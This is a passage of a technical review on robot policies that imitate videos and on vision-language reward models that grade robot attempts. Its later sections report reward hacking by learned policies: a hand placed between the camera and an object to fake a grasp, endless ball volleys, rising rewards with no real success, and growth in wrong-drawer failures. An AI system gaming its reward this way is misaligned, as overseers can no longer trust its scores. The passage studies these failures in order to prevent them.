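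One experiment replaced the video with blank frames to test whether the policies needed it. Over 60 rollouts on three tasks, Vid2Robot still succeeded 23% of the time and BC-Z 5%. The video mattered a great deal, but the scene alone was sometimes enough. The blank frames may also have disrupted the policy because they were unfamiliar, so 23% may understate how often a policy can succeed without a video.

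### Why training may teach a policy to ignore the video

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right action in training and lets the policy ignore the specification. *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot's recent history and a text instruction are often enough to predict its next movement. For example, if a gripper is already carrying a mug towards an open cupboard, the policy can predict what comes next with little help from a video.

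The clearest measurements of this problem concern text. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA without any instructions and compared it with a version that received them. Across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the version without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the normal version 47.8%. They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a simulator benchmark with four groups of tasks:

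| LIBERO tasks | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three groups, each scene has only one task, so the robot can tell what to do from the scene alone. In the Goal group, the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer is used for several tasks. This group has ten tasks, and 9.8% is about what a policy would score by guessing among them.

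Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

I(instruction; action | view) ≤ H(instruction | view)

Once the robot has seen the scene, the left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the action, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is. If four instructions are equally likely in a scene, the right side is 2 bits. If scenes with a cabinet always come with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, and training cannot teach the policy to use the instruction in those scenes.

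These experiments show that many tasks don't require the instruction, but they don't show that an ordinary VLA ignores it. The normal version scored 97.4% on the Goal tasks, which it could not have done without using the text. Stronger evidence that VLAs can ignore the instruction comes from tests that change it in a familiar scene. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* reports that π0.5 succeeded only 1% or 2% of the time in each of the four LIBERO groups when tested this way. Missing skills may explain part of this, but the robot was physically able to do the tasks, since a system in which GPT-6 Astra directed a further-trained π0.5 and several hand-written movement tools succeeded 85% to 100% of the time.

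The way researchers pair human videos with robot runs can also keep a policy from learning to follow the details of a video. Suppose they match any human video of stacking blocks with any robot run of stacking blocks. The person may have started with the left block and the robot with the right one. The video then identifies the task but not how the robot carried it out, so the policy learns to use the video as a task label. If the scene already identifies the task, the policy doesn't need the video.

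One remedy is to change the training objective. Lian and colleagues reward the model when its representation of actions makes the instruction easier to infer than it is from the scene alone. This raised success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. Zero-WAM, which predicts both future camera images and actions, is also trained to predict several moments further ahead in the robot's run. The robot's recent history is less useful for predicting these later moments, which encourages the policy to use the video. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues trained it on 74,200 human videos that they generated from robot recordings, covering about 8,600 tasks. Each video shows the same task as the robot's run but is not aligned with it moment by moment, and the background, viewpoint and object placement often differ.

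### Matching each video to one particular run

*Entangle* changes both the pairing and the objective. Its dataset contains about 21,000 pairs in which the human video and the robot run match in viewpoint, objects and timing. For about 5,300 of these, people watched a recorded robot run and re-enacted it in step. For the rest, generative models replaced the robot's arms with human hands, and a vision-language model rejected clips that no longer matched the original.

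They then added a *contrastive loss*, which compares the predicted actions with several recorded runs of the same task:

loss = −log [ exp(−d(Â, A₊)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−d(Â, Aⱼ)/τ) ]

The loss compares the series of actions the policy predicts with A₊, the recorded run that belongs to the video. The sum covers A₊ and the other runs of the same task in the training batch. The function d is the mean squared difference between two series of actions, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly these differences count. The loss is small when the prediction is much closer to A₊ than to the other runs, so training moves the prediction towards A₊ and away from the others.

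Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the video shows the left route. A policy that uses only the task's identity may predict a path down the middle, equally far from both runs. The fraction is then 1/2 and the loss is 0.69. If the predicted path is instead 0.1 from the left run and 0.3 from the right one, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The loss does not remove every shortcut. If the objects stood in different places in the two runs, the policy could identify the right run from the robot's camera view, without the video. The loss also rewards copying the person's route whether they chose it for a reason or took it by chance.

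### How well Entangle follows the video

The Entangle paper tested its model on seven simulated tasks left out of the model's simulator training, with 300 attempts per task. It also trained a version without human videos. The Zero-WAM results come from its own paper, which used the same tasks and success criteria.

| Task | Entangle without video | Entangle | Zero-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object on a scale | 25% | 46% | 25% |
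| Move a seal to a target | 56% | 92% | 47% |
| Open a microwave | 20% | 27% | 59% |
| Put a stapler on a pad | 58% | 87% | 69% |
| Put bread in a basket | 93% | 90% | 35% |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 69% | 74% | 85% |
| Stack three blocks | 2% | 70% | 9% |
| Average | 46.2% | 69.5% | 46.95% |

Without video, Entangle did about as well as Zero-WAM on average, so the gap between the two systems cannot all come from better use of the video. They also started from different pretrained models. Comparing Entangle with and without video is more informative, and it shows that the video's value depends on the task. When bread sits next to a basket, the goal is fairly obvious. But when three loose blocks sit on a table, nothing in the scene indicates that red should go at the bottom and blue on top, and on this task the video raised success from 2% to 70%.

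Each simulated task used a single fixed video, so these results don't show whether the robot would switch tasks if someone changed the video but not the scene. Huang and colleagues propose testing any such policy this way.

The real-robot tests come closer, because some of the tasks are ones that the scene would never suggest. In the "unusual goals" task, the robot had to tip a block out of a dustpan, put a pen in the dustpan and lay a brush on top of the pen holder. Like π0.7's reversed fridge task, this goes against what the robot would normally do with the objects. Other tasks were to stack blocks in a particular order, trace four letters with a computer mouse, wring a towel, sweep with a cup, and reach a cup through an opening on the left. None of the complete tasks was in the training data. The table gives average scores out of 100 over ten trials per task:

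| Version | Blocks | Mouse | Towel | Unusual goals | Sweeping | Obstacles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92 | 96 | 76 | 91 | 84 | 62 | 83.5 |
| No contrastive loss | 89 | 53 | 83 | 79 | 64 | 20 | 64.7 |
| Short training clips only | 84 | 80 | 71 | 66 | 75 | 0 | 62.7 |
| No adaptive horizon | 89 | 71 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 28 | 61.3 |
| Videos of other runs of the task | 76 | 26 | 7 | 35 | 66 | 38 | 41.3 |

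Each trial starts at 100 points and loses some for each mistake, so these scores are not success rates. The penalty for choosing the blocks in the wrong order is only 10 points, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that the robot followed the order in the video. The score on the obstacle task is more informative because the penalty for taking the wrong route is 30 points.

Pairing each training video with the run it showed made the largest difference. When the researchers trained the policy with videos of other runs of the same task, it still did fairly well with the blocks, but its towel score fell from 76 to 7. This fits the idea that loosely paired videos mainly teach the policy what the task is. The contrastive loss helped most with the mouse and the obstacles, where the robot had to follow a particular path. Without it, the policy drifted towards an average of the possible routes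 and hit the obstacle.

The *adaptive horizon* limits how long the robot moves before it checks the video and its cameras again. In each round, the policy receives 2.4 seconds of video and predicts 24 movements, which also take 2.4 seconds. The software uses the network's attention weights to measure how much each predicted movement draws on the video. If three movements in a row draw on it only weakly and without focusing on any particular moment, the robot carries out only the movements before them, but always at least six, and the policy predicts again. Without this rule, the robot carried out all 24 movements every time, and the average score fell to 61.3.

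The video then advances by the duration of the robot's movements. This works while the robot keeps pace with the person, but Entangle does not measure how much of the task is done, so the video continues even if the robot drops the towel.

### Does a banana used as a brush show a grasp of intent?

In one demonstration, a person swept a plastic block into a dustpan with a brush. The robot, which had no brush or dustpan, used a banana to sweep a wooden block into a cardboard box. The training pairs always showed the same objects in the video and the robot's scene, so the robot had not seen substitutions like this in training.

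The robot could have used the banana this way because it understood the purpose of sweeping, or because it picked up the nearest long object and repeated the person's movement. The Imitator Game treats substitutions like this as a test of whether a robot has understood the task or its purpose, but one success doesn't show which explanation is right. *Entangle* presents the banana as a single example and gives no success rate. A better test would offer the banana alongside a less similar but more suitable tool, such as a flat piece of card, or require a different movement to get the block into the box.

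Other examples in the same paper suggest that the robot follows the motion in the video. In one, a person passes a pen from one hand to the other and puts it in a holder. When the table was empty, the robot still went through the whole handover with nothing in its grippers. Someone who understood that the aim was to put the pen away would have had no reason to do this. In another, a person swings a cloth in a circle and tosses it. The policy trained with the contrastive loss copied the turn of the wrist more closely but failed to toss the cloth, while the policy trained without it moved differently and succeeded.

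Still, Entangle can adapt what it copies to the scene. It changed its grasp when pens lay at a different angle, and it applied a way of wiping a picture frame to a stand. Its behaviour best fits copying the motion of the objects, with some flexibility about which objects to use. Vid2Robot had shown a simpler form of this flexibility. When the object from the video was missing, it applied the demonstrated action to a different object in 34% of 120 attempts, compared with 17.5% for BC-Z. After a video of someone standing a cola can upright, it chose a green can over a bag of chips or a banana, which could reflect either the can's shape or its function.

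### Scenes that allow more than one task

In *See Once, Then Act*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ViVLA, a policy that receives both a video and a text instruction. They used the LIBERO Goal scenes, where the same layout allows several tasks, and held two of the ten tasks out of training. When given a video of a robot doing the task, ViVLA succeeded in 62% of attempts at the held-out tasks, compared with 7% for the best policy that received only text.

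ViVLA was also tested without the video on a real robot, with ten trials per task. It still succeeded in 90% of attempts at two familiar tasks. On three new tasks, its success rate fell from 80% to 30%, from 60% to 10%, and from 70% to 0%. Training had sometimes deliberately omitted the video, so ViVLA had encountered its absence before. Testing only familiar tasks would have made the video seem to matter little.

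*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the timing problem that Entangle leaves open. It estimates how far the robot has progressed through the demonstrated task and selects the matching part of the video. On new tasks, the robot succeeded 21% of the time when given the whole video at once, 29% when given a section chosen by elapsed time, and 45% when given a section chosen by progress. Training the policy to also predict the robot's version of what came next in the video, instead of the robot's view a fixed time later, raised this to 62%. When a person moved an object during the task, success fell by only nine percentage points. However, HOST also receives a text instruction, and the paper reports no separate test of scenes that allow several tasks.

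*ICLR* (Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), short for in-context imitation learning with visual reasoning, provides the most direct test. Every test scene allowed several tasks, as did every scene in the real-robot training data, so the policy could not learn to guess the task from the objects on the table. The demonstrations were recordings of a human-controlled robot and included its actions, so the results may not carry over to videos of people.

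Before each movement, the policy predicts a *trace* of five points on the camera image that shows where the gripper will go. The demonstrations contain the same kind of trace. In 60 attempts at each type of task, the policy poked the right object 71.7% of the time and scored 60.0% on pick-and-place, where picking up the object but misplacing it earned half credit. An otherwise similar policy without traces scored 48.3% on poking and 22.5% on pick-and-place. When only the robot's own run had traces, the scores were 51.7% on poking and 40.8% on pick-and-place.

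Wrong-object failures remained common even with this training. Nguyen and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts at each of two tasks, poking and pick-and-place. The trace led to the wrong object in 45% of the poking failures, and to the wrong object or container in 40% of the pick-and-place failures. In the rest, the trace was correct but the robot missed the object, failed to grasp it or put it down in the wrong place.

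## How do vision-language models judge whether a robot did the task?

A person can find wrong-object failures by watching a few dozen recorded attempts, but a robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward for every attempt. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on two tasks in runs of 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so each run produced at least 85 attempts to label.

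A visual reward model automatically scores the robot's attempt at a task. It also has to determine which features of the task matter, and how it does so depends on its design.

### Distance to a goal image

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, present VIP, which needs only a goal image. A network φ turns any camera image into a list of numbers, called features. The score S of an image o, given the goal image g, is

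S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖₂

The reward for a movement is S after the movement minus S before it, so the robot gains reward whenever the features get closer to those of the goal.

The network learns from videos of people, without captions or records of their actions. The last frame of each clip serves as the goal, as in hindsight relabelling. Training adjusts the features so that the distance between a frame's features and the goal's reflects how much time is left in the clip.

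A planner that used VIP's rewards succeeded about 30% of the time on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each seen from three cameras, and 44% of the time with a larger search. With features from other image networks, a larger search often made the results worse because the planner found movements that scored well without doing the task. On a real robot, Ma and colleagues used VIP's rewards to give more weight to the most useful moments in about 20 demonstrations per task. Success rates on four tasks, with ten attempts each, rose from 10–50% to 60–100%.

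Like RoboJEPA's goal-matching score, this formula has no term for relevance. Suppose the features were two numbers, the distances of a mug and a kettle from their places in the photo. If the mug is 3 units away and the kettle 4, the total distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Putting the mug in place lowers the distance to 4, which earns a reward of 1. Putting the kettle in place then lowers it to 0, which earns a reward of 4, even if the user doesn't care about the kettle. Real features are less literal, but nothing in VIP's training indicates what a particular user cares about.

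### Matching words to images

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, extended VIP to written goals. A second network ψ turns an instruction l into features of the same kind, and the score, apart from a constant factor, is the cosine similarity of the two:

S(o; l) = φ(o) · ψ(l) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖ψ(l)‖)

Training combines VIP's objective with a contrastive one, which raises the similarity between a video's last frame and its caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

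The instruction "put the mug on the tray" doesn't mention the kettle, so the score is less likely to depend on the kettle. But the score now depends on what the network associates with "mug" and "tray". The network is trained to match whole images to whole sentences, and no one labels which object each word refers to.

Ma and colleagues found that scores changed less smoothly over a video when the goal was text rather than an image. A planner using the text scores succeeded 1.3% of the time in the simulated kitchen. Training the model further on data from that simulator raised this to 20%. In a second simulator, the same step raised success from 30% to 55%.

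*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why similarity can mislead. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their features may be similar even though the outcomes differ. In three game-like environments, reward models of this type still gave high scores when the researchers reversed a video, added "do not" to the instruction or swapped the order of two steps.

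### Progress and grades from video

In the third design, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a video of the attempt. The simplest version is a success detector, which outputs yes or no. TOPReward, for example, asks an existing model whether the attempt completes the task and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

Other versions estimate how much of the task is done. For a successful recording with T frames, the usual training target at frame t is

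p_t = t / T

so the model should output 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. A model can also give one grade to the finished attempt, as RoboReward does.

Vision-language models can use the order of events, but they still have to connect each word to the right object. They may also need more detailed instructions than a person would. In an example from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a robot makes coffee, and the model's estimate of its progress stalled or fell during the task with a brief instruction but rose steadily with a detailed one.

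### How RoboReward learns to grade failures

RoboReward is a pair of models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that grade attempts as follows:

| Grade | Final scene |
|---|---|
| 5 | Meets every requirement |
| 4 | Misses one minor requirement |
| 3 | Shows good progress but misses a major requirement or several requirements |
| 2 | Shows a small, insufficient change |
| 1 | Shows no relevant change, for example because the robot handled the wrong object |

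Lee and colleagues chose grades after simulated tests on three tasks, where policies trained with a learned pass-or-fail reward performed much worse than those trained with a learned progress score.

The rubric partly defines which details matter, but it sets the same priorities for every user. Under the detailed guidelines, the main object's identity and its position relative to other objects are major requirements, while a small error in orientation can be minor. The grader should ignore objects that the task doesn't need. Like a goal image, the grade mainly concerns the final scene, so it may not reflect how the robot got there.

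Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the researchers made failures out of successes. They kept the video and changed the instruction:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions that it would satisfy only partly or not at all.
2. A second language model writes one instruction for each grade from 1 to 4.
3. GPT-5 mini checks the grades against the rubric and rejects inconsistent sets.

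For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no success if the instruction is to clean the pot. The researchers also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished. They added attempts from RoboArena, a collection of human-scored real policy tests that includes natural failures. This gave about 45,000 training examples.

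Without the artificial failures, the 4-billion-parameter model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades on the full benchmark but barely changed on the RoboArena part.

### The benchmark and the robot tests

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on the benchmark, which has 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot. They measured mean absolute error, the average difference between a model's grade and the correct one. The general-purpose models date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

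| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

RoboReward 8B improved on the model it started from by 0.23 grades overall but by only 0.08 on RoboArena. Most of its advantage therefore comes from test failures generated by the same procedure as its training failures. GPT-5 mini's high rank also warrants some caution, because the model helped produce and check the grades. One person then verified each test example, but could see the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it.

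In the training runs on the real arm, the policy received a goal image and the reward models received text. These are the success rates over 20 trials per task:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

### A closed drawer with full marks

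Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, partly to estimate progress. Lee and colleagues describe three of its mistakes:

- The robot missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave 5 out of 5.
- The robot pulled the drawer open, but the model gave 2 out of 5.
- The robot appeared to be holding the monkey above the towel at the end, but the model gave 5 out of 5.

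Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe each video. It identified the objects well, but for the closed drawer it described the gripper grasping the handle and dragging the box. For the open drawer, its description ended with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp" the handle. For the monkey, it described a completed placement. They suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence.

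"Pull the drawer out" is a clear instruction, so these are mainly errors of perception, and a more precise instruction might not have prevented them. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate the problem and do not report how often each mistake occurred.

### Learning from comparisons

A progress target such as t / T makes little sense for a failed attempt. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again, it is hard to say how much of the task is done at each moment. It is easier to say that a successful attempt is better than this one, and Liang and colleagues built Robometer around such comparisons.

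The model has 4 billion parameters and learned from more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot and of people. In training, it receives an instruction and two videos, reduced to eight frames each, and predicts which video does the task better. The pairs come from three sources:

- a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different scores
- videos of two different tasks, where only one matches the instruction
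- a successful video and a version that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work

The loss for the comparison is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the better video. It is 0.22 when q is 0.8 and 1.61 when q is 0.2. Training adds this loss to separate losses for progress and success, and the trained model can score a single video.

The Robometer paper tests its model on 976 new recordings from three universities, including robots and camera angles absent from the model's training. It measures the rank correlation between each model's final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. Robometer still scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its advantage does not come only from having more examples. When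 trained without the comparisons or the failed attempts, it scored 0.31.

Robometer chose the right video 98% of the time when the two videos showed different tasks, and 83% of the time when they showed better and worse attempts at the same task. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until they have a visible effect, and that it may miss rare types of failure.

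They also used both models to train a robot to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot moved a different object. During training, RoboReward identified 6 successes and wrongly accepted 45 failures, while Robometer identified 18 successes and accepted no failures. RoboReward's training data included wrong-object examples graded 1, but these evidently weren't enough to prevent the error in this scene.

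The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. This comparison somewhat disadvantages RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues designed to grade finished attempts. Here it graded attempts in progress, and a score of 5 ended the attempt immediately, so it had many chances to make a mistake. The two models also judged different attempts, because each was used to train a separate policy.

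### Which mistakes do more harm?

A *false positive* is a failed attempt the model scores as a success, and a *false negative* is a success scored as a failure. False positives are especially common early in training because most attempts fail then. Suppose a robot succeeds 5% of the time, as the arm did with the monkey before training, and the model misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures. In 100 attempts, it rewards about 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures, so two-thirds of the rewards are wrong. Once the robot succeeds 90% of the time, the same model rewards 81 successes and one failure, and misses nine successes.

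A false positive encourages the robot to repeat the wrong behaviour. But after a false negative, the robot can still learn from a later success, unless the model misses nearly every success.

Huang and colleagues tested this by adding errors to an otherwise perfect reward. One version left out some of the correct rewards, and the other gave small extra rewards at wrong locations. The extra rewards lowered the final score more than the omissions did. However, the two kinds of error were not equally frequent, because the extra rewards covered a percentage of the whole map, while the omissions removed a percentage of the correct rewards, which were much rarer.

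They also give a theoretical argument. If a reward never overestimates how close the agent is to its goal, there is a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one. False negatives don't change this limit, but false positives can raise it. The limit describes the worst case, so the argument doesn't prove that false positives do more harm in every task.

In the same three games, agents rewarded by real vision-language models scored lower than an agent that received only the game's own rare rewards, although in one game the difference was tiny. A stricter reward, which required a high match and was given only once, tripled one agent's score in a navigation game but lowered the same agent's score in a survival game. Huang and colleagues caution that their games had very rare rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. The bowl results, from a real robot,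 fit this pattern, but that experiment did not vary the two kinds of error separately.

### What a benchmark average hides

Mean absolute error does not distinguish between rewarding a robot for complete failures and grading its successes a little too strictly. A model that gives 5 instead of 1 to one attempt in ten, and grades the rest correctly, has an average error of 0.4. A model that gives 4 instead of 5 to four attempts in ten, and grades the rest correctly, has the same average error.

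Averages over many datasets also hide large differences between datasets. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. It ranked higher than GPT-5 overall, but on a set of tasks such as laying a table, its error was 1.20 and GPT-5's was 0.28.

Another common measure is whether a model's progress estimate rises steadily during successful videos. An estimate based only on elapsed time would get a perfect score. The version of Robometer trained only on progress targets scored 0.93 out of 1, close to the full model's 0.94, but it was only half as good as the full model at ranking successes and failures.

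*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average can hide how poorly a model detects wrong-object failures. In a simulator, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers measured how often Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.85 across all failures, but only 0.54 for those in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

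The overall figure is a weighted average:

A(all failures) = λ × A(wrong object) + (1 − λ) × A(other failures)

Each A is the chance that a success scores higher than a failure of that type, and λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. In this test λ was about 0.17, so A for the other failures must have been about 0.91. In most of those, the robot made little progress, which is easy to recognise. The more often a robot fails in obvious ways, the less this average shows whether the model can tell one drawer from another. This matters for training because Luo and colleagues found that optimising a policy on such scores can make wrong-object failures more common.

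## What does a robot learn when it is trained on such a judge's scores?

Reinforcement learning makes a policy better at earning reward, so if a robot can get a high score without doing its task, training may teach it to do that instead. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers then added thick white lines to the image to help people judge depth.

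In that case, the people misjudged what they saw and the reward model learned from their mistake. A reward model can also be wrong about situations that nobody has judged. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post about the same project, describes agents that stopped receiving human feedback early in training. They kept reaching new situations, and the reward model overestimated the reward for some of them. One agent learned to hit a ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win the point.

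### Classifiers trained on goal images

A developer can also turn goal images into a reward by training a classifier to distinguish pictures of the finished task from other pictures. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability of success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that this often fails because the policy can reach states unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier may wrongly classify some of them as successes. A fixed set of negative examples prevents this only if it covers everything the robot could do.

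Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method called VICE, which keeps updating the classifier:

1. Collect examples of the finished task.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Train the classifier to distinguish the examples from these states.
4. Train the policy on the classifier's output, then return to step 2.

If the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, that state becomes a negative example in the next round. The policy's real successes become negative examples too, but they look like the positive ones. A state equally common in both sets gets a score near 1/2, while a state that only the policy reaches gets a score near 0.

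VICE outperformed a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random movements in two tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. On average, it ended up about 2.7 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and about 0.6 metres with VICE. In the other, an arm had to push a cylinder to a target, and VICE reduced the final distance by more than half.

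The pushing task required 10,000 examples of success. Singh and colleagues report that VICE typically needs about 50,000 when the examples are images, far more than a user could photograph. Their version needs far fewer because the robot sometimes asks a person whether it has succeeded.

### High scores without success

Vision-language models can judge a task without any goal images, but policies also exploit their mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on an assembly task with a metal nut, using only such a model's verdicts as the reward. Across five training runs, the rewards rose while true success stayed at zero. The model often judged an attempt successful as soon as the robot had picked up the nut.

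To address this, the researchers rewrite the instruction before training. A second model proposes new wordings, and the software keeps the one that best separates finished from unfinished moments in a few demonstrations. In a can-moving task, the judge accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips with the original instruction. With the new wording it accepted none, but it rejected 31.2% of finished clips. The researchers accepted this trade-off because they consider false positives more harmful. These figures come from the three demonstrations the software used to choose the wording, so the judge may make more errors on new attempts. Still, when a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot, it succeeded clearly more often with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and about as often as with a hand-written test of success.

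Some of the new instructions specify which details matter. One requires a mug to be fully under the coffee machine, and another tells the judge to ignore slight rotation. But the demonstrations show only successful runs, so the unfinished clips are early moments of the right task, and none shows a robot completing the same action with the wrong object.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of exploitation across 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Each robot started with random movements and learned only from a model's scores. Robots reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini. These general-purpose models mostly failed by giving high scores to attempts that didn't do the task. Robots reached the same level on 24 tasks with the SOLE-R1 model, which describes what has changed in the video before it estimates progress.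 When it failed, its scores were more often too flat or noisy to learn from. A version trained without failed attempts was much easier to exploit, because it gave high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal.

### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

In these cases, a developer who measured true success would notice that something was wrong. In experiments published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues found a problem that measuring success would not reveal, because success rises at the same time.

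The researchers used the simulated cabinet with the partly open upper drawer, and the robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and failed the requested task. After the policy had learned from demonstrations, the researchers trained it on 5,040 further attempts per run, with Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies with true completion as the reward, which the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer was open.

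They tested each policy on the same 512 starting conditions. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the average changes in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

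The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points on either side of these figures. Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs. All the policies started from the same point and had the same amount of training, so the choice of reward explains the difference. Three more runs with Robometer and three with true completion gave a similar result.

The result also held on a real arm. The researchers ran three policies trained on each reward 40 times each, without further training. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2%, and the true-completion policies in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with true completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

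Testing the reward model beforehand might also have missed the problem, because Robometer scored well overall on the original policy's attempts (0.85) but poorly at separating successes from wrong-object failures (0.54).

Although the instruction "open the middle drawer" specified which drawer to open, Robometer recognised the type of task but not the drawer named. When the researchers rescored recorded attempts with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one (0.75 against 0.60). RoboReward made the same mistake.

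Robometer classified no failures as successes when Liang and colleagues used it to train a robot to move a bowl. Two drawers in one cabinet may be harder to tell apart than a bowl and the objects around it. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the mismatched videos and instructions came from different tasks across the whole dataset. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

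### Why both outcomes grow

A standard formula explains how a reward model can rank successes slightly above wrong-object failures and still make both more common. Suppose π₀ is the policy before training, and training looks for a policy π that maximises

(average score under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's attempts differ from the old policy's, and β sets the penalty for that difference. Let r(τ) be the score of a complete attempt τ, and define

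π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is the best possible policy. Adding up the probabilities of all attempts with the same outcome gives

new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) for that outcome) / (average of exp(r/β) for all attempts)

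When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average for all attempts. A wrong-object failure can meet that condition even if it scores lower than a success, because most of the original policy's attempts were failures that made little progress and kept the average low.

On the drawer task, the average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. This implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. With β = 0.5, the calculation is:

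| Outcome | Old share | Average score | exp(score/0.5) | Old share × exp | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

The fifth column adds up to 2.08, and dividing each entry by this total gives the new shares. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. The measured shares after training were about 27%, 25% and 48%.

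This simplified example uses one average score per outcome, although the average of exp(r/β) also depends on how widely the scores vary. Its β of 0.5 is only illustrative. Luo and colleagues used the score of every attempt and chose β to match the measured rise in the average score. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across eight training runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

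The formula therefore predicted the direction of both changes but underestimated the growth in wrong-object failures. It can only change how often the original policy's behaviours occur, while real training also creates new ones. The training also limited the size of each update instead of applying the exact penalty in the formula.

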